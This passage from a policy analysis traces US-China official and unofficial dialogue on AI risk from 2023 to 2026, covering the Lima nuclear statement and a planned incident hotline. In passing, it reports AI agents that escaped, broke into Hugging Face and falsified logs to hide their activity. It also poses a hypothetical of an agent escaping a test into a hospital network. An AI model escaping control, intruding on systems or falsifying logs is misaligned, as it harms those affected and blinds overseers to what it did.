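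Futurism found the Venice statement relatively vague about what the risks were and how they might come about. The scientists who met in London were more specific, predicting that people with minimal resources would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. They wanted governments and developers to set thresholds, in a legal compact, at which a model must undergo testing and its release must wait. They also called for compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids.

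The organisers have a clear route to Chinese officials. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* describes how they presented the Beijing and Shanghai statements to senior Chinese officials. By the organisers' account, the officials were enthusiastic about the Beijing statement, though they may have been being polite to their guests. The scientists also met policymakers in Venice, which made that meeting closer to Track 1.5. But none of the five meetings took place in the United States, and the organisers do not describe an equivalent session with senior American officials.

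A month after the London meeting, Bessent announced the planned US-China protocol on non-state actors, the danger the scientists had just emphasised. However, the release of Mythos that April had given both governments a more obvious reason to worry about hackers.

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, also convenes Track 2 dialogues. In May 2026 Singapore hosted its second international exchange on safety research, which led to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The paper covers what scientists should study, so researchers can act on much of it without a treaty.

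These channels continued through a lapse in official talks, much as the longer chain in Northern Ireland survived after the other was exposed. They are less likely to add credibility in the way Pruitt describes, because that depends on having different people at each end. An official who hears the same advice from both groups may be hearing it from the same people. Kwok-Yan Lam, for example, heads Singapore's AI Safety Institute and also signed the IDAIS statements in Beijing and Venice.

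### Did the experts bring about the November 2024 statement?

The strongest candidate for a Track 2 success on AI is Biden and Xi's agreement in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. People connected with the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue have claimed some of the credit. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who led the American team, said they were proud that the presidents had endorsed a principle the experts agreed on. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helps fund the dialogue, went further and traced the agreement to the publication of the glossary. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits five years of the dialogue with laying the groundwork.

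The experts did agree first, since Brookings reported their common understanding in spring 2024, shortly before the first official talks and about half a year before the presidents met. The experts wrote that humans must "maintain control over" the final decision to use nuclear weapons, and the presidents used similar wording when they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision". But Forrest's version doesn't fit the dates, because the teams published the glossary in August 2024, after they had agreed on the principle.

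The American side of the agreement can be explained without Track 2. Digital Watch's *Biden and Xi reach agreement to restrict AI in nuclear weapons decisions* notes that Washington had long held that AI should not replace human judgement on nuclear weapons, and had wanted to raise the subject with Beijing. Before Biden and Xi met in November 2023, Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund said in Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) that the White House was interested in talking to China about limiting AI's role in nuclear command.

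China's part in the statement needs explaining. NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reports that China had never made one like it before. As recently as July, a commentator wrote in The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground on Military Use* (2024) that keeping AI out of nuclear command had never appealed to Beijing as an option in negotiations with Washington.

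The dialogue could have helped to change this by giving Chinese officials wording that their own experts had already tried out on Americans, but no public Chinese document shows that it did. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) presents the agreement as building on a "candid and constructive dialogue on AI" and on the two countries' support for each other's UN resolutions. It doesn't mention the experts' dialogue, though this means little because leaders seldom thank private experts in a readout. The agreement also has other plausible explanations. It demanded very little of either country, and one expert told Breaking Defense that "even the craziest dictator" could probably agree to it. Biden was also about to leave office and wanted to secure his gains with Xi.

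A related case also suggests that agreement among experts is not enough to change policy. The Carnegie Endowment and a Chinese partner ran a Track 2 project on cyberattacks against nuclear command systems, which either side could mistake for the start of a nuclear attack. Jiang (2026) writes that the project's points "were not reflected" in US-China policy. Restraint in cyber operations would probably have required the two militaries to give up more than a general promise about human control would.

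The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue probably made the 2024 statement easier to reach, but the evidence does not show that the two presidents needed the dialogue to reach it. A briefing note or a Chinese official's memoir could settle the question. Xiao Qian makes the smaller claim that the dialogue built understanding and trust among the experts, while tension between the two countries limited its progress.

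### Familiar faces, independence and authority

Critics of Track 2 complain that the same people keep coming back. This is true of IDAIS, where 21 of the 32 people who signed in Shanghai had signed at least one earlier statement, including a few who work for the organisers. Guest and colleagues reply that repeated meetings build stronger relationships and that returning participants already know the rules, but they also see value in newcomers, who broaden the group. The 11 new signatories in Shanghai included a co-founder of the Chinese AI company Stepfun. In the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, the Chinese side draws on nearly 30 experts, some of whom contribute without attending every round.

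The worry that Chinese participants may not speak independently is harder to answer. Guest and colleagues accept that Chinese participants will on average have closer ties to their government than Americans do, and that this may limit what they can say. Several IDAIS signatories, for instance, have led the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which receives money from the central and city governments. Soviet scientists at Pugwash were in a similar position, and Guest and colleagues do not think such ties are a reason to exclude anyone. Close ties may even help when the purpose is to get an idea to the Chinese government, but they make a joint statement weaker evidence of what Chinese scientists would say on their own.

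Agreement among scientists does not bind a state either. In Beijing in March 2024, the IDAIS scientists proposed red lines for AI development. Sixteen months later, in Shanghai, they were still asking governments to establish red lines. The organisers do not claim any power to bind governments. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, describes unofficial dialogue as a supplementary channel that can build expert consensus to support official talks "eventually". On Tomlin's scale, experts can suggest parameters and help a government identify a problem and compare its options, but only governments can commit themselves to negotiating.

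At a Brookings event in October 2026, Kyle Chan said that official talks matter, even if they start small, because they show that China's leaders have given the "green light" (China Daily, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026). He proposed that the governments begin with "selective sharing" of limited information about AI incidents, some of it already public. Experts could practise with the public part among themselves, but officials would have to decide whether to share the rest.

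## The first US-China government talks on AI, 2023 to 2025

The United States and China held official talks on AI once before the long gap that Xiao complained of. On 15 November 2023, Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments should discuss AI. Officials met for a day in Geneva six months later. They never held a second round, although the two presidents agreed on one sentence about nuclear weapons before Biden left office.

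### What the presidents agreed at Woodside

The White House covered AI in one sentence of its readout, saying that the leaders had "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" and to improve AI safety through talks between the two governments. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), lists the talks among several areas for "dialogue and cooperation" and does not connect them with risk. In his remarks, Xi grouped AI with climate change, as a new field in which the two countries had shared interests.

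This small difference caused trouble later. American controls on chip exports are a separate subject if the talks are about a danger, but if they are about cooperation, a Chinese official can reasonably ask why the United States is withholding the technology the two countries are supposed to cooperate on. Xi told Biden at the same meeting that export controls, investment screening and sanctions seriously hurt China's interests, and asked him to lift the sanctions.

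Neither government announced an agenda, a date, or how senior the officials would be. They were more specific about other subjects, setting up a working group on illegal drugs and naming the military talks that would resume. The American readout ends with a list of subjects for continuing consultations between officials, which includes agriculture and disability but not AI.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, were privately convinced that AI required some cooperation. But he said they felt much less urgency than the Americans did and expected a long process. After meeting Wang in Bangkok in January 2024, Sullivan had said the dialogue could start within a few months, according to the South China Morning Post's *China-US talks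 in Bangkok yield ‘useful’ discussions on Taiwan, other issues*.

### The Geneva meeting, 14 May 2024

The two governments described the agenda differently before the meeting started. An American official told reporters that it would focus on risk and safety, particularly in advanced systems, and would not aim at "any particular deliverables" (Nextgov, *US, China to meet on AI risks*, 2024). *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’* (Han, 2024) reported that the officials would also discuss how each country defined "risk" and "safety". Washington expected no joint statement and ruled out technical collaboration. *U.S. kicks off AI safety talks with China* (Axios, 2024) adds that American "technology protection policies", which would cover export controls, were not up for negotiation.

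China's Foreign Ministry announced a wider agenda. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), the two sides would discuss technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", which could include chips.

The table compares the two readouts. The American one is the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), and the newsletter Geopolitechs translated the Chinese one in full.

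| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | Tarun Chhabra, the White House's senior director for technology and national security, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology | Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania |
| Other bodies present | Commerce Department | The ministries for science and for industry, the state planning commission, the cyberspace regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office |
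| What it says it argued for | Safe, secure and trustworthy systems, with benefits for developing countries too | AI that serves people, and a global framework with the UN in the leading role |
| What it complained about | "Misuse of AI", including by China | American restrictions on China in AI |

The talks lasted seven hours and took place in a hotel. The Japan Times (2024) reported that each side had about nine officials, and that both delegations stressed that they wanted to avoid nightmare scenarios such as a computer starting a nuclear war. Neither government listed its defence ministry among those present. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the meeting as focused on military applications. That is hard to reconcile with the attendance lists or with what American officials told reporters beforehand, though the nuclear question clearly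 came up.

Each government used its readout to accuse the other. The White House accused China of misusing AI but did not explain what it meant by misuse. In a commentary, Geopolitechs thought it probably meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights, and that American officials needed to raise these subjects for voters in an election year. China's complaint was clearer, though translations differ in how strongly they word it. The version published by the Chinese government, CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), uses the phrase "restrictions and repression", while Geopolitechs translates it as "restrictions and pressure".

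Participants describe a worse meeting than either readout does. Four of them told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese delegation treated their worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned the conversation to export controls. The only participant the newspaper names is an American, Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department. A Chinese delegate might well remember that the Americans wanted to talk about hypothetical disasters and refused to discuss a policy that was hurting Chinese companies at the time.

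According to the Chinese readout, the two sides agreed on one point, that AI brings both opportunities and risks, and reaffirmed what the presidents had agreed in California. They issued no joint statement, as the Americans had predicted, and neither readout gave a date for another meeting. *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement* quotes Helen Toner, an analyst at Georgetown University, as saying that the real test would be whether the talks continued.

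For a while, a second round of talks seemed possible. Sullivan went to Beijing in late August, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024) reports that the two sides had agreed to hold one on AI "at an appropriate time". The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024) does not mention a second round. It includes AI safety only among the Woodside commitments whose "next steps" the two men discussed, but reports that a telephone call between military commanders was to take place "in the near future".

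### The Lima statement, 16 November 2024

Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, eleven days after Trump won the presidential election. According to the White House, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed that both countries should develop military AI prudently.

China published two accounts the next day. The main one, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), includes the sentence on nuclear weapons but omits the need to address AI risks and the call for prudence in military AI. A few hours later, a ministry spokesperson's summary, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), included both in nearly the same words as the American text. The omission may have been ordinary editing. The sentence on nuclear weapons appears in all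 three documents, so it does not depend on one government's word, unlike the later claim about military AI at Shenzhen.

The statement is political and not a treaty. The presidents signed no joint text, and affirming a need is weaker than promising to act. Sullivan told reporters in Lima (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024) that the readout would present the point as an agreement, but his colleagues wrote "affirmed". Asked whether Trump would carry out what the two presidents had discussed, Sullivan said he had no assurances.

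The sentence also does not define human control. A government could let AI analyse the warning of an attack, rank the possible responses and recommend one, then have an officer approve it within a minute or two, and it is unclear whether that would count. The presidents did not arrange for either country to check on the other, which would have meant opening each country's most secret systems to inspection.

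Even so, the wording took more than a year to negotiate, according to Sullivan (2026) in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*. He writes that it took this long because Chinese officials distrust American proposals for reducing risk, and because agreeing would visibly separate China from Russia, which had opposed similar language in international bodies. When a reporter in Lima reminded him that China had recently declined to sign a document with a similar provision at a meeting in Seoul, Sullivan would not say what had changed.

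This point succeeded when the wider conversation in Geneva had not, probably mainly because neither country had to give up anything it wanted to keep. Sullivan said he saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand nuclear weapons to AI. The statement did not slow any company or affect the supply of chips. Each government also stood to gain from the other's assurance, because a machine's mistake in one country could destroy both. Officials in Geneva had already found that they shared this fear, and experts in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue had tried similar wording.

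The Lima statement required little of China, but that can't fully explain why Xi made it, since the Seoul document would have required little more. Lima added a bilateral setting and a deadline. Xi could make the statement as the equal of the American president, at a meeting where he wanted to show that relations would stay steady under the next one. This is a guess about his motives, but it would fit the fuller Chinese account, which describes the meeting as mainly about managing the transition.

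Former officials also regard nuclear risk as unusually promising. For *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*, Kimmel asked seven people who had taken part in official US-China dialogues to rate twelve subjects for talks on AI. They thought only two had a better than even chance of producing a useful dialogue: nuclear risk, and using new models to repair weaknesses in open-source software. The sample is tiny, and the respondents answered in 2026, when they already knew that talks on nuclear risk had worked once.

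### After January 2025

Trump took office on 20 January 2025. Sullivan says he told the incoming team that they "should really pick up that dialogue", but that their approach was far more laissez-faire and they did not seem particularly interested. Although Sullivan had served the previous president and had every reason to make his successors look careless, his account is consistent with the absence of a second round in 2025 and with the administration's view of AI as a race to win.

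A week after the Geneva meeting, RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, warned that a Trump administration might suspend bilateral talks on AI. The talks lapsed instead, with no further meeting scheduled when the new administration took office.

The dispute over chips continued after Trump succeeded Biden. In October 2025 the American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue agreed that Trump had generally continued Biden's policies, including restrictions on selling some advanced AI chips to China (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, *Consensus Agreement*, 2025). China applied pressure of its own that autumn by announcing severe controls on exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for microchips and other parts of AI systems.

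Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October 2025, but the AI talks did not resume. Their meeting shows that the talks did not lapse because the two governments were unable to meet at the highest level. They evidently considered other subjects more urgent.

In May 2026 Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told the Los Angeles Times that there was almost no support among American policymakers for formal discussions with China on governing AI. He said this was because they believed the AI race would have only one winner.

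### Why there was no second round

Many American accounts blame the choice of delegates. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) says the United States brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while China brought foreign policy experts who wanted relief from export controls. Brookings also calls the meeting a mismatch. Geopolitechs noted that China had put its North America department in charge instead of its arms control department, which suggests that China saw the meeting as a matter of its relations with the United States.

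The official delegation lists make it less convincing that China sent people who could not discuss the technology. China sent its science and industry ministries and the regulator that supervises its AI companies, while both leaders of the American team were policy officials. The Chinese delegation may have included people who could discuss the technology but were instructed to discuss something else. If so, a different delegation with the same instructions would not have helped much.

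Singer argues more persuasively that the two sides came to discuss different things. Karman Lucero, writing in Project Syndicate in August 2024, attributed the American agenda to the limits of federal power. The US government has broad authority over AI in national security but much less elsewhere, so its officials concentrated on concrete risks they could manage themselves. The Chinese side also came to discuss development and global governance.

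Sullivan and Remler disagree about why the Chinese showed so little interest in loss of control. Sullivan thinks they were sincere. American companies were racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, while China was more concerned with using AI in its economy, so the extreme risks seemed remote to it. Remler doubts that China was ever as indifferent to AGI or as ignorant of its dangers as it claimed. His evidence is mostly from 2026, when leaders of Chinese laboratories complained openly that they lacked the computing power to keep up. For 2024, Sullivan's explanation better fits the limited concern that Siddiqui and colleagues found in Chinese documents.

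People in both countries cite export controls to explain why the talks stalled, but each side blames the other. Sullivan says Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Experts quoted in the state-run Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) thought American "hegemony" was undermining the two countries' efforts. Singer describes the outline of a bargain he calls "chips for safety", in which the United States would ease its controls and China would commit to stronger safety measures. He says it was rejected in 2024 and should be again. The bargain was closer to a negotiation than anything on the American agenda, but Washington had ruled it out before the delegations met.

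The American election is a simpler possible explanation. In the summer of 2024, Chinese officials could not know who would be president the following January, and a phrase like "at an appropriate time" would let them wait for the result.

These explanations can all be partly true, so it helps to ask how well each accounts for the main events.

| Explanation | No second round in 2024 | Agreement in Lima | No talks in 2025 |
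|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong delegations | Weak: either government could have sent other people | Fits, since the presidents settled the point | Does not explain it |
| No shared agenda | Strong | Strong: both feared the same event | Partly explains it |
| Export controls | Partial: China still agreed in August to another round | Weak: Xi objected to the controls and agreed anyway | Partial: the controls largely continued |
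| US election | Partial: there were almost six months between Geneva and the vote | Fits, since Biden had little time left | Strong: the new team showed little interest |

The lack of a shared agenda best explains why the talks stalled in 2024, and the change of US administration best explains why they remained stalled in 2025. US export controls made it harder to agree on an agenda, because China cared more about them than about the subject the Americans had brought. But the controls did not make agreement impossible. In Lima, Xi criticised the Biden administration's "small yard, high fence" policy of tight restrictions on a narrow range of technology, and still agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

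This judgement relies heavily on American witnesses. A Chinese delegate's memoir could overturn it, for instance by showing that Beijing had offered dates for a second round and received no answer.

### Where the talks stood on the scale

On frontier AI risk as a whole, the two governments got only partway through the first of Tomlin's steps. Both said publicly that AI was dangerous enough to discuss. China wanted an international framework under the UN, while the United States said it had come to exchange views. Neither offered to negotiate limits with the other.

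The two governments got much further on control of nuclear weapons. If Sullivan is right about the year of negotiation, authorised officials exchanged wording on a named subject until both presidents could endorse it, so the two countries had moved beyond prenegotiation on this one sentence. Little about how they did so is public. Kimmel mentions that the governments launched a working group on nuclear command and control in 2024, but neither government's readouts describe it. The agreed sentence is also too vague to count as a specific commitment.

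The wider talks lapsed after a single meeting, too soon to have become repetitive. Neither government suspended them, whereas China had suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control in July 2024. The start of the lapse is hard to date. Counting from Trump's inauguration makes his administration responsible, but by then officials had already gone eight months without meeting. A lapse can be easier to end than a suspension. When the two governments agreed to a new round in May 2026, as Chow reported, neither had to withdraw a demand first.

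## The renewed US-China talks of 2026

By May 2026 American and Chinese officials had gone two years without formal talks on AI. Shortly before Trump's state visit to Beijing that month, officials quietly discussed reviving the talks and possibly creating an emergency channel. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* reports that Anthropic's new model, Mythos, had alarmed both governments. A senior American official told reporters that the White House wanted a channel for communicating about AI like those it already had in other areas. The plan for an emergency channel therefore predates the break-ins by AI agents that summer.

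### From Beijing to Shenzhen

In Beijing the presidents agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", in the words of the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). They chartered a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, and agreed that their governments would begin talks on AI. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, with contributions from specialists, describes the promise of the new channels as uncertain.

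On 21 July Reuters reported that the AI talks would be held in September. Four of its sources said Bessent would lead the American side, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. The technology policy consultant Paul Triolo did not expect a first meeting to solve any major problem, but he thought the officials might agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

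Bessent and He Lifeng discussed AI in New York on 20 September, during the eighth round of their trade consultations. The rest of the round dealt with tariff cuts, the two new boards and the extension of an earlier trade arrangement, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry, quoted in CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, called the AI discussion the first dialogue on AI under the trade consultations. With that wording, the ministry did not have to mention the 2024 Geneva meeting, which the Foreign Ministry had run.

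Xi's state visit followed within days. Before the presidents met, American officials announced plans for an incident line, but *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. On 26 September both governments published lists of outcomes, which each included a continuing dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents.

In his speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that each side should be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents involving its own models. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Global Times (2026) reported that Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI, and that he said the key to keeping up the momentum was to carry out what the two leaders had already agreed. China's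 account gives no details of how the channel for incident warnings would work.

### Comparing the two governments' texts

The American text from September is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reproduces almost in full. The Chinese text is an eight-point list, which CCTV News published in Chinese as *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026). Both describe a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, followed by a channel for incidents. These sentences match so closely that officials had probably agreed on them together, but the text around them differs.

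| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" or SI, which the White House says both leaders agreed to use | "Artificial intelligence" throughout |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | In November |
| Neighbouring items | Iran, the Second World War alliance and nuclear arms control | Drug enforcement and two giant pandas |
| Nuclear arms control | Trump advocated negotiations between the United States, Russia and China | Not in the list |
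| Human control of AI, Shenzhen | Bessent, in an interview, reported an understanding about military decisions | Xi called for AI to remain under human control, with no mention of military systems |

Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake, and he has said that all American documents will use the new term. After the September talks he wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it, and the White House fact sheet described this as an agreement between the two leaders. China's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording" and that all parties could discuss the matter further. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* noted that China had neither confirmed nor denied Trump's version. Chinese documents still use "AI".

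The name matters little, but the episode is a reason to be cautious about Bessent's larger claim from Shenzhen, that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. VOA, the US government's broadcaster, found no such understanding in any written statement released after the talks. Trump's account was vaguer. He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, though at the summit in Shenzhen he had rejected any global rules for the technology.

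Bessent also described the understanding in two ways. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and later that "no major military operation" should begin without human involvement. The first version would require a person to take part each time an automated air defence system chose a target, while the second would allow a general to approve the operation and leave the targets to the machine. Centrum.cz also asked whether a commander must confirm every strike.

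Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. He thought commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations unless governments clearly defined which decisions humans must make. If Bessent's account is right, the two presidents have gone well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But only the US has described their understanding, whereas both governments put the 2024 statement in writing.

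### Why the talks resumed in 2026

The talks were easier because AI systems had become more alarming, the two presidents got on well, and American officials were confident of their lead. Some of these circumstances explain the timing better than others.

Trump spoke in September of a "truly great friendship" with Xi dating from his own election in 2016 (The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026)). Bessent said that American and Chinese leaders had never met so often in a single year. Frequent summits help because each one gives officials a deadline for having something ready. But the AI talks did not resume when Trump and Xi met in October 2025, so a good relationship between them was evidently not enough.

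The administration also thought it was ahead in 2025, and took this as a reason to race. By 2026 it had changed its view of what its lead allowed it to do. In The Straits Times, Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested that Trump's belief in the American lead "gives him more leeway" to approve discussions. Asia Times (2026) reported the opposite account from Chinese commentators, who claimed that Washington had asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, particularly after Beijing signed up partners for its new AI organisation in July. Each public could therefore believe that its own government was negotiating from strength, which probably made the talks easier to defend at home, whichever account was more accurate.

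The new factor in 2026 was alarm, over Mythos before the Beijing summit and over the escaped agents before the Washington summit. VOA reported that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, which would make it even harder for a foreign government to tell an accident from an attack.

China had another reason to want information. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment said in a Reuters report carried by ThePrint that the Chinese side had expressed concern about whether the United States sufficiently regulated its most advanced models. Most publicly known incidents had involved American companies. A channel would let Beijing hear about the next incident from Washington instead of the press, without requiring China to accept any limit on its own laboratories in return.

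The United States would not slow down either. On the day he welcomed Xi, Trump wrote about AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is," and added that China took the same position. He may have overstated China's enthusiasm. Still, both presidents could accept a dialogue and a warning line without slowing anyone down.

### AI at the trade table

According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, diplomats and White House security officials ran the 2024 talks, which Washington saw as a specialised channel for managing risk. Beijing saw them more as a way to support the whole relationship, somewhat like earlier talks on climate. Now that Bessent and He handle AI alongside tariffs, the American arrangement is closer to Beijing's view of what the talks are for.

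The change may simply reflect Bessent's role as the administration's lead official on relations with China, but its practical effects are considerable. Bessent and He are much more senior than the delegates who went to Geneva and can take a problem straight to their presidents. They also have other reasons to keep meeting. The Geneva channel had nothing else to sustain it and did not survive the change of American president, which Asia Society attributes mainly to how the channel was staffed. A dialogue attached to the trade consultations will probably last at least as long as the two countries have tariffs to discuss.

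Discussing AI alongside farm exports and rare earths leaves less time for it, and an official who wants something on one subject can hold back on another. Chips are the obvious example. According to Mint, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule of 16 November that tightened access to advanced processors. Bessent travelled to Shenzhen with Trump the same week. He can keep export controls off the AI agenda, but his Chinese counterparts know that his department helped write them.

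Another difficulty is expertise, since a finance ministry knows how to run sanctions and calm markets but does not test AI models or defend networks. Brookings lists who should take part among the questions to settle, along with how to treat open-source models and China's access to American ones. Technical staff could join the delegations, but the armed forces are harder to include. The September outcomes cover military crisis communication in a separate memorandum between the two militaries, but an escaped AI agent may at first look like a cyberattack. A warning from the Treasury to a vice-premier's office would then have to reach Chinese commanders before they reacted.

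Trade officials have made progress on a narrower subject. The Board of Trade began work in late September with a group on agriculture, which met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November to discuss product regulation and market access (Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026)). Neither government has announced a comparable working group for AI.

### What an incident channel needs

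Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at an American laboratory on a Saturday night and enters a Shanghai hospital's computer network. Nobody ordered this, and nobody in Washington knows about it yet.

The laboratory has to notice the incident and tell its government. Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, since officials cannot pass on warnings they have not received. The company would have to report quickly, and its report might be wrong. If the agent has tampered with its own logs, as the agents at Hugging Face tried to do, the company may not know for days what the agent did.

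American officials must then decide whether this is an "incident". Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes accidents or unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks using AI. The hospital case falls into the first category. A government that had ordered an attack would be unlikely to announce it, so for deliberate attacks the channel would mainly be useful when the culprits were criminals whom neither government controlled.

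It may also be unclear which government should give a warning. Bessent spoke of each side warning about its own models. That division is clear enough when a company runs the model on its own computers. But anyone can download an open-weight Chinese model, and if a gang in Florida used one to attack a port in China, each government could plausibly expect the other to give the warning.

The threshold for an alert is a separate problem from the definition. A low threshold could produce so many alerts that officials stop paying attention, while a high one might leave the channel unused until a disaster. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The break-in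 at Hugging Face, one of the incidents that made a channel seem necessary, would have called for an alert under Triolo's test but probably not under Chan's. The breach of the Australian government portal falls outside both tests as they stand because it happened in a third country.

The channel also needs people to make and answer calls, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither government had said who they would be. Triolo thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutions or at new regulators. Those people would understand the message but might lack the authority to act on it. Sisson would want an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure to reach both leaders quickly. So the channel probably needs a technical desk staffed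 around the clock and a rule for when the desk must alert a minister.

The caller must also decide how much to reveal. The hospital's engineers would want to know how the agent got in so they could close the gap. The answer might expose a weakness that exists in American hospitals too, or show how capable an unreleased model is. Triolo expects that how well the channel holds up in tense periods will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. The caller could still give a useful first warning by saying only that an agent from the caller's country is in the hospital's network, that nobody sent it, and that the company is trying to stop it.

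Neither government has said what should follow such a message. The Chinese side might ask for the logs, or for proof that the laboratory had shut the agent down. It would also have to judge whether the warning was true, because a government that had ordered the break-in could use the line to call it an accident. A prompt warning would be more convincing than one that arrived after China had complained. If the hospital noticed the intruder before the laboratory did, Beijing would need to use the line to ask a question, but Bessent's description covers only warnings.

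Some experts hope for more than alerts. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Reuters that a channel for both sides to share observations and jointly monitor incidents would be an important start. Joint monitoring would require more trust than a hotline does, because the two sides would have to share information steadily, including about events that harmed nobody.

### Whether the November round took place

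By 5 December 2026, neither government had announced that the November round had taken place, and no news report had described it. Only one outlet, Taiwan's UDN, had given a date. Its *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November and that their teams had been working on the agenda and participant list, partly online.

There are reasons to doubt this report. It names no official who confirmed the date, and the date was the day after Thanksgiving, when few American officials are at work. It also says the two sides agreed in September to meet again within the fourth quarter, whereas both governments' texts specify November. A caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published three days before the supposed meeting, still gave only the month.

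The lack of any announcement afterwards is stronger evidence that Bessent and He did not meet on AI on 27 November. Xinhua reported the September discussion of AI within a day, in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), and China's Commerce Ministry announced the farm talks the day after they ended. At least one government would probably have mentioned a meeting between Bessent and He by 5 December. Less senior officials could have met quietly.

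The Americans may also count the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen as the promised exchange. The Korea Times took the White House's phrase "by November 2026" to refer to that meeting, and Bessent had said it would advance the dialogue. On that reading Washington met its deadline, but the reading is generous, since a few remarks between presidents could hardly include the comparison of testing methods that Bessent had promised. Expectations had been low anyway. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal was to begin a conversation about how each country saw the risks.

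The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend and that the two would meet there, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). It would be their fourth meeting of the year. Neither government has announced a session on AI, and the trade truce, which expires in January, will probably take up much of the time.

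### How far the talks have got

The White House's September fact sheet describes an agreement to talk about AI, not to negotiate. It says that Trump advocated "negotiations" with China and Russia on nuclear weapons, but that the US and China agreed only to "exchange views" on AI. American officials evidently chose not to ask for a negotiation on AI. Kosygin had used much the same phrase as "exchange views" in February 1967, sixteen months before his government agreed to arms talks.

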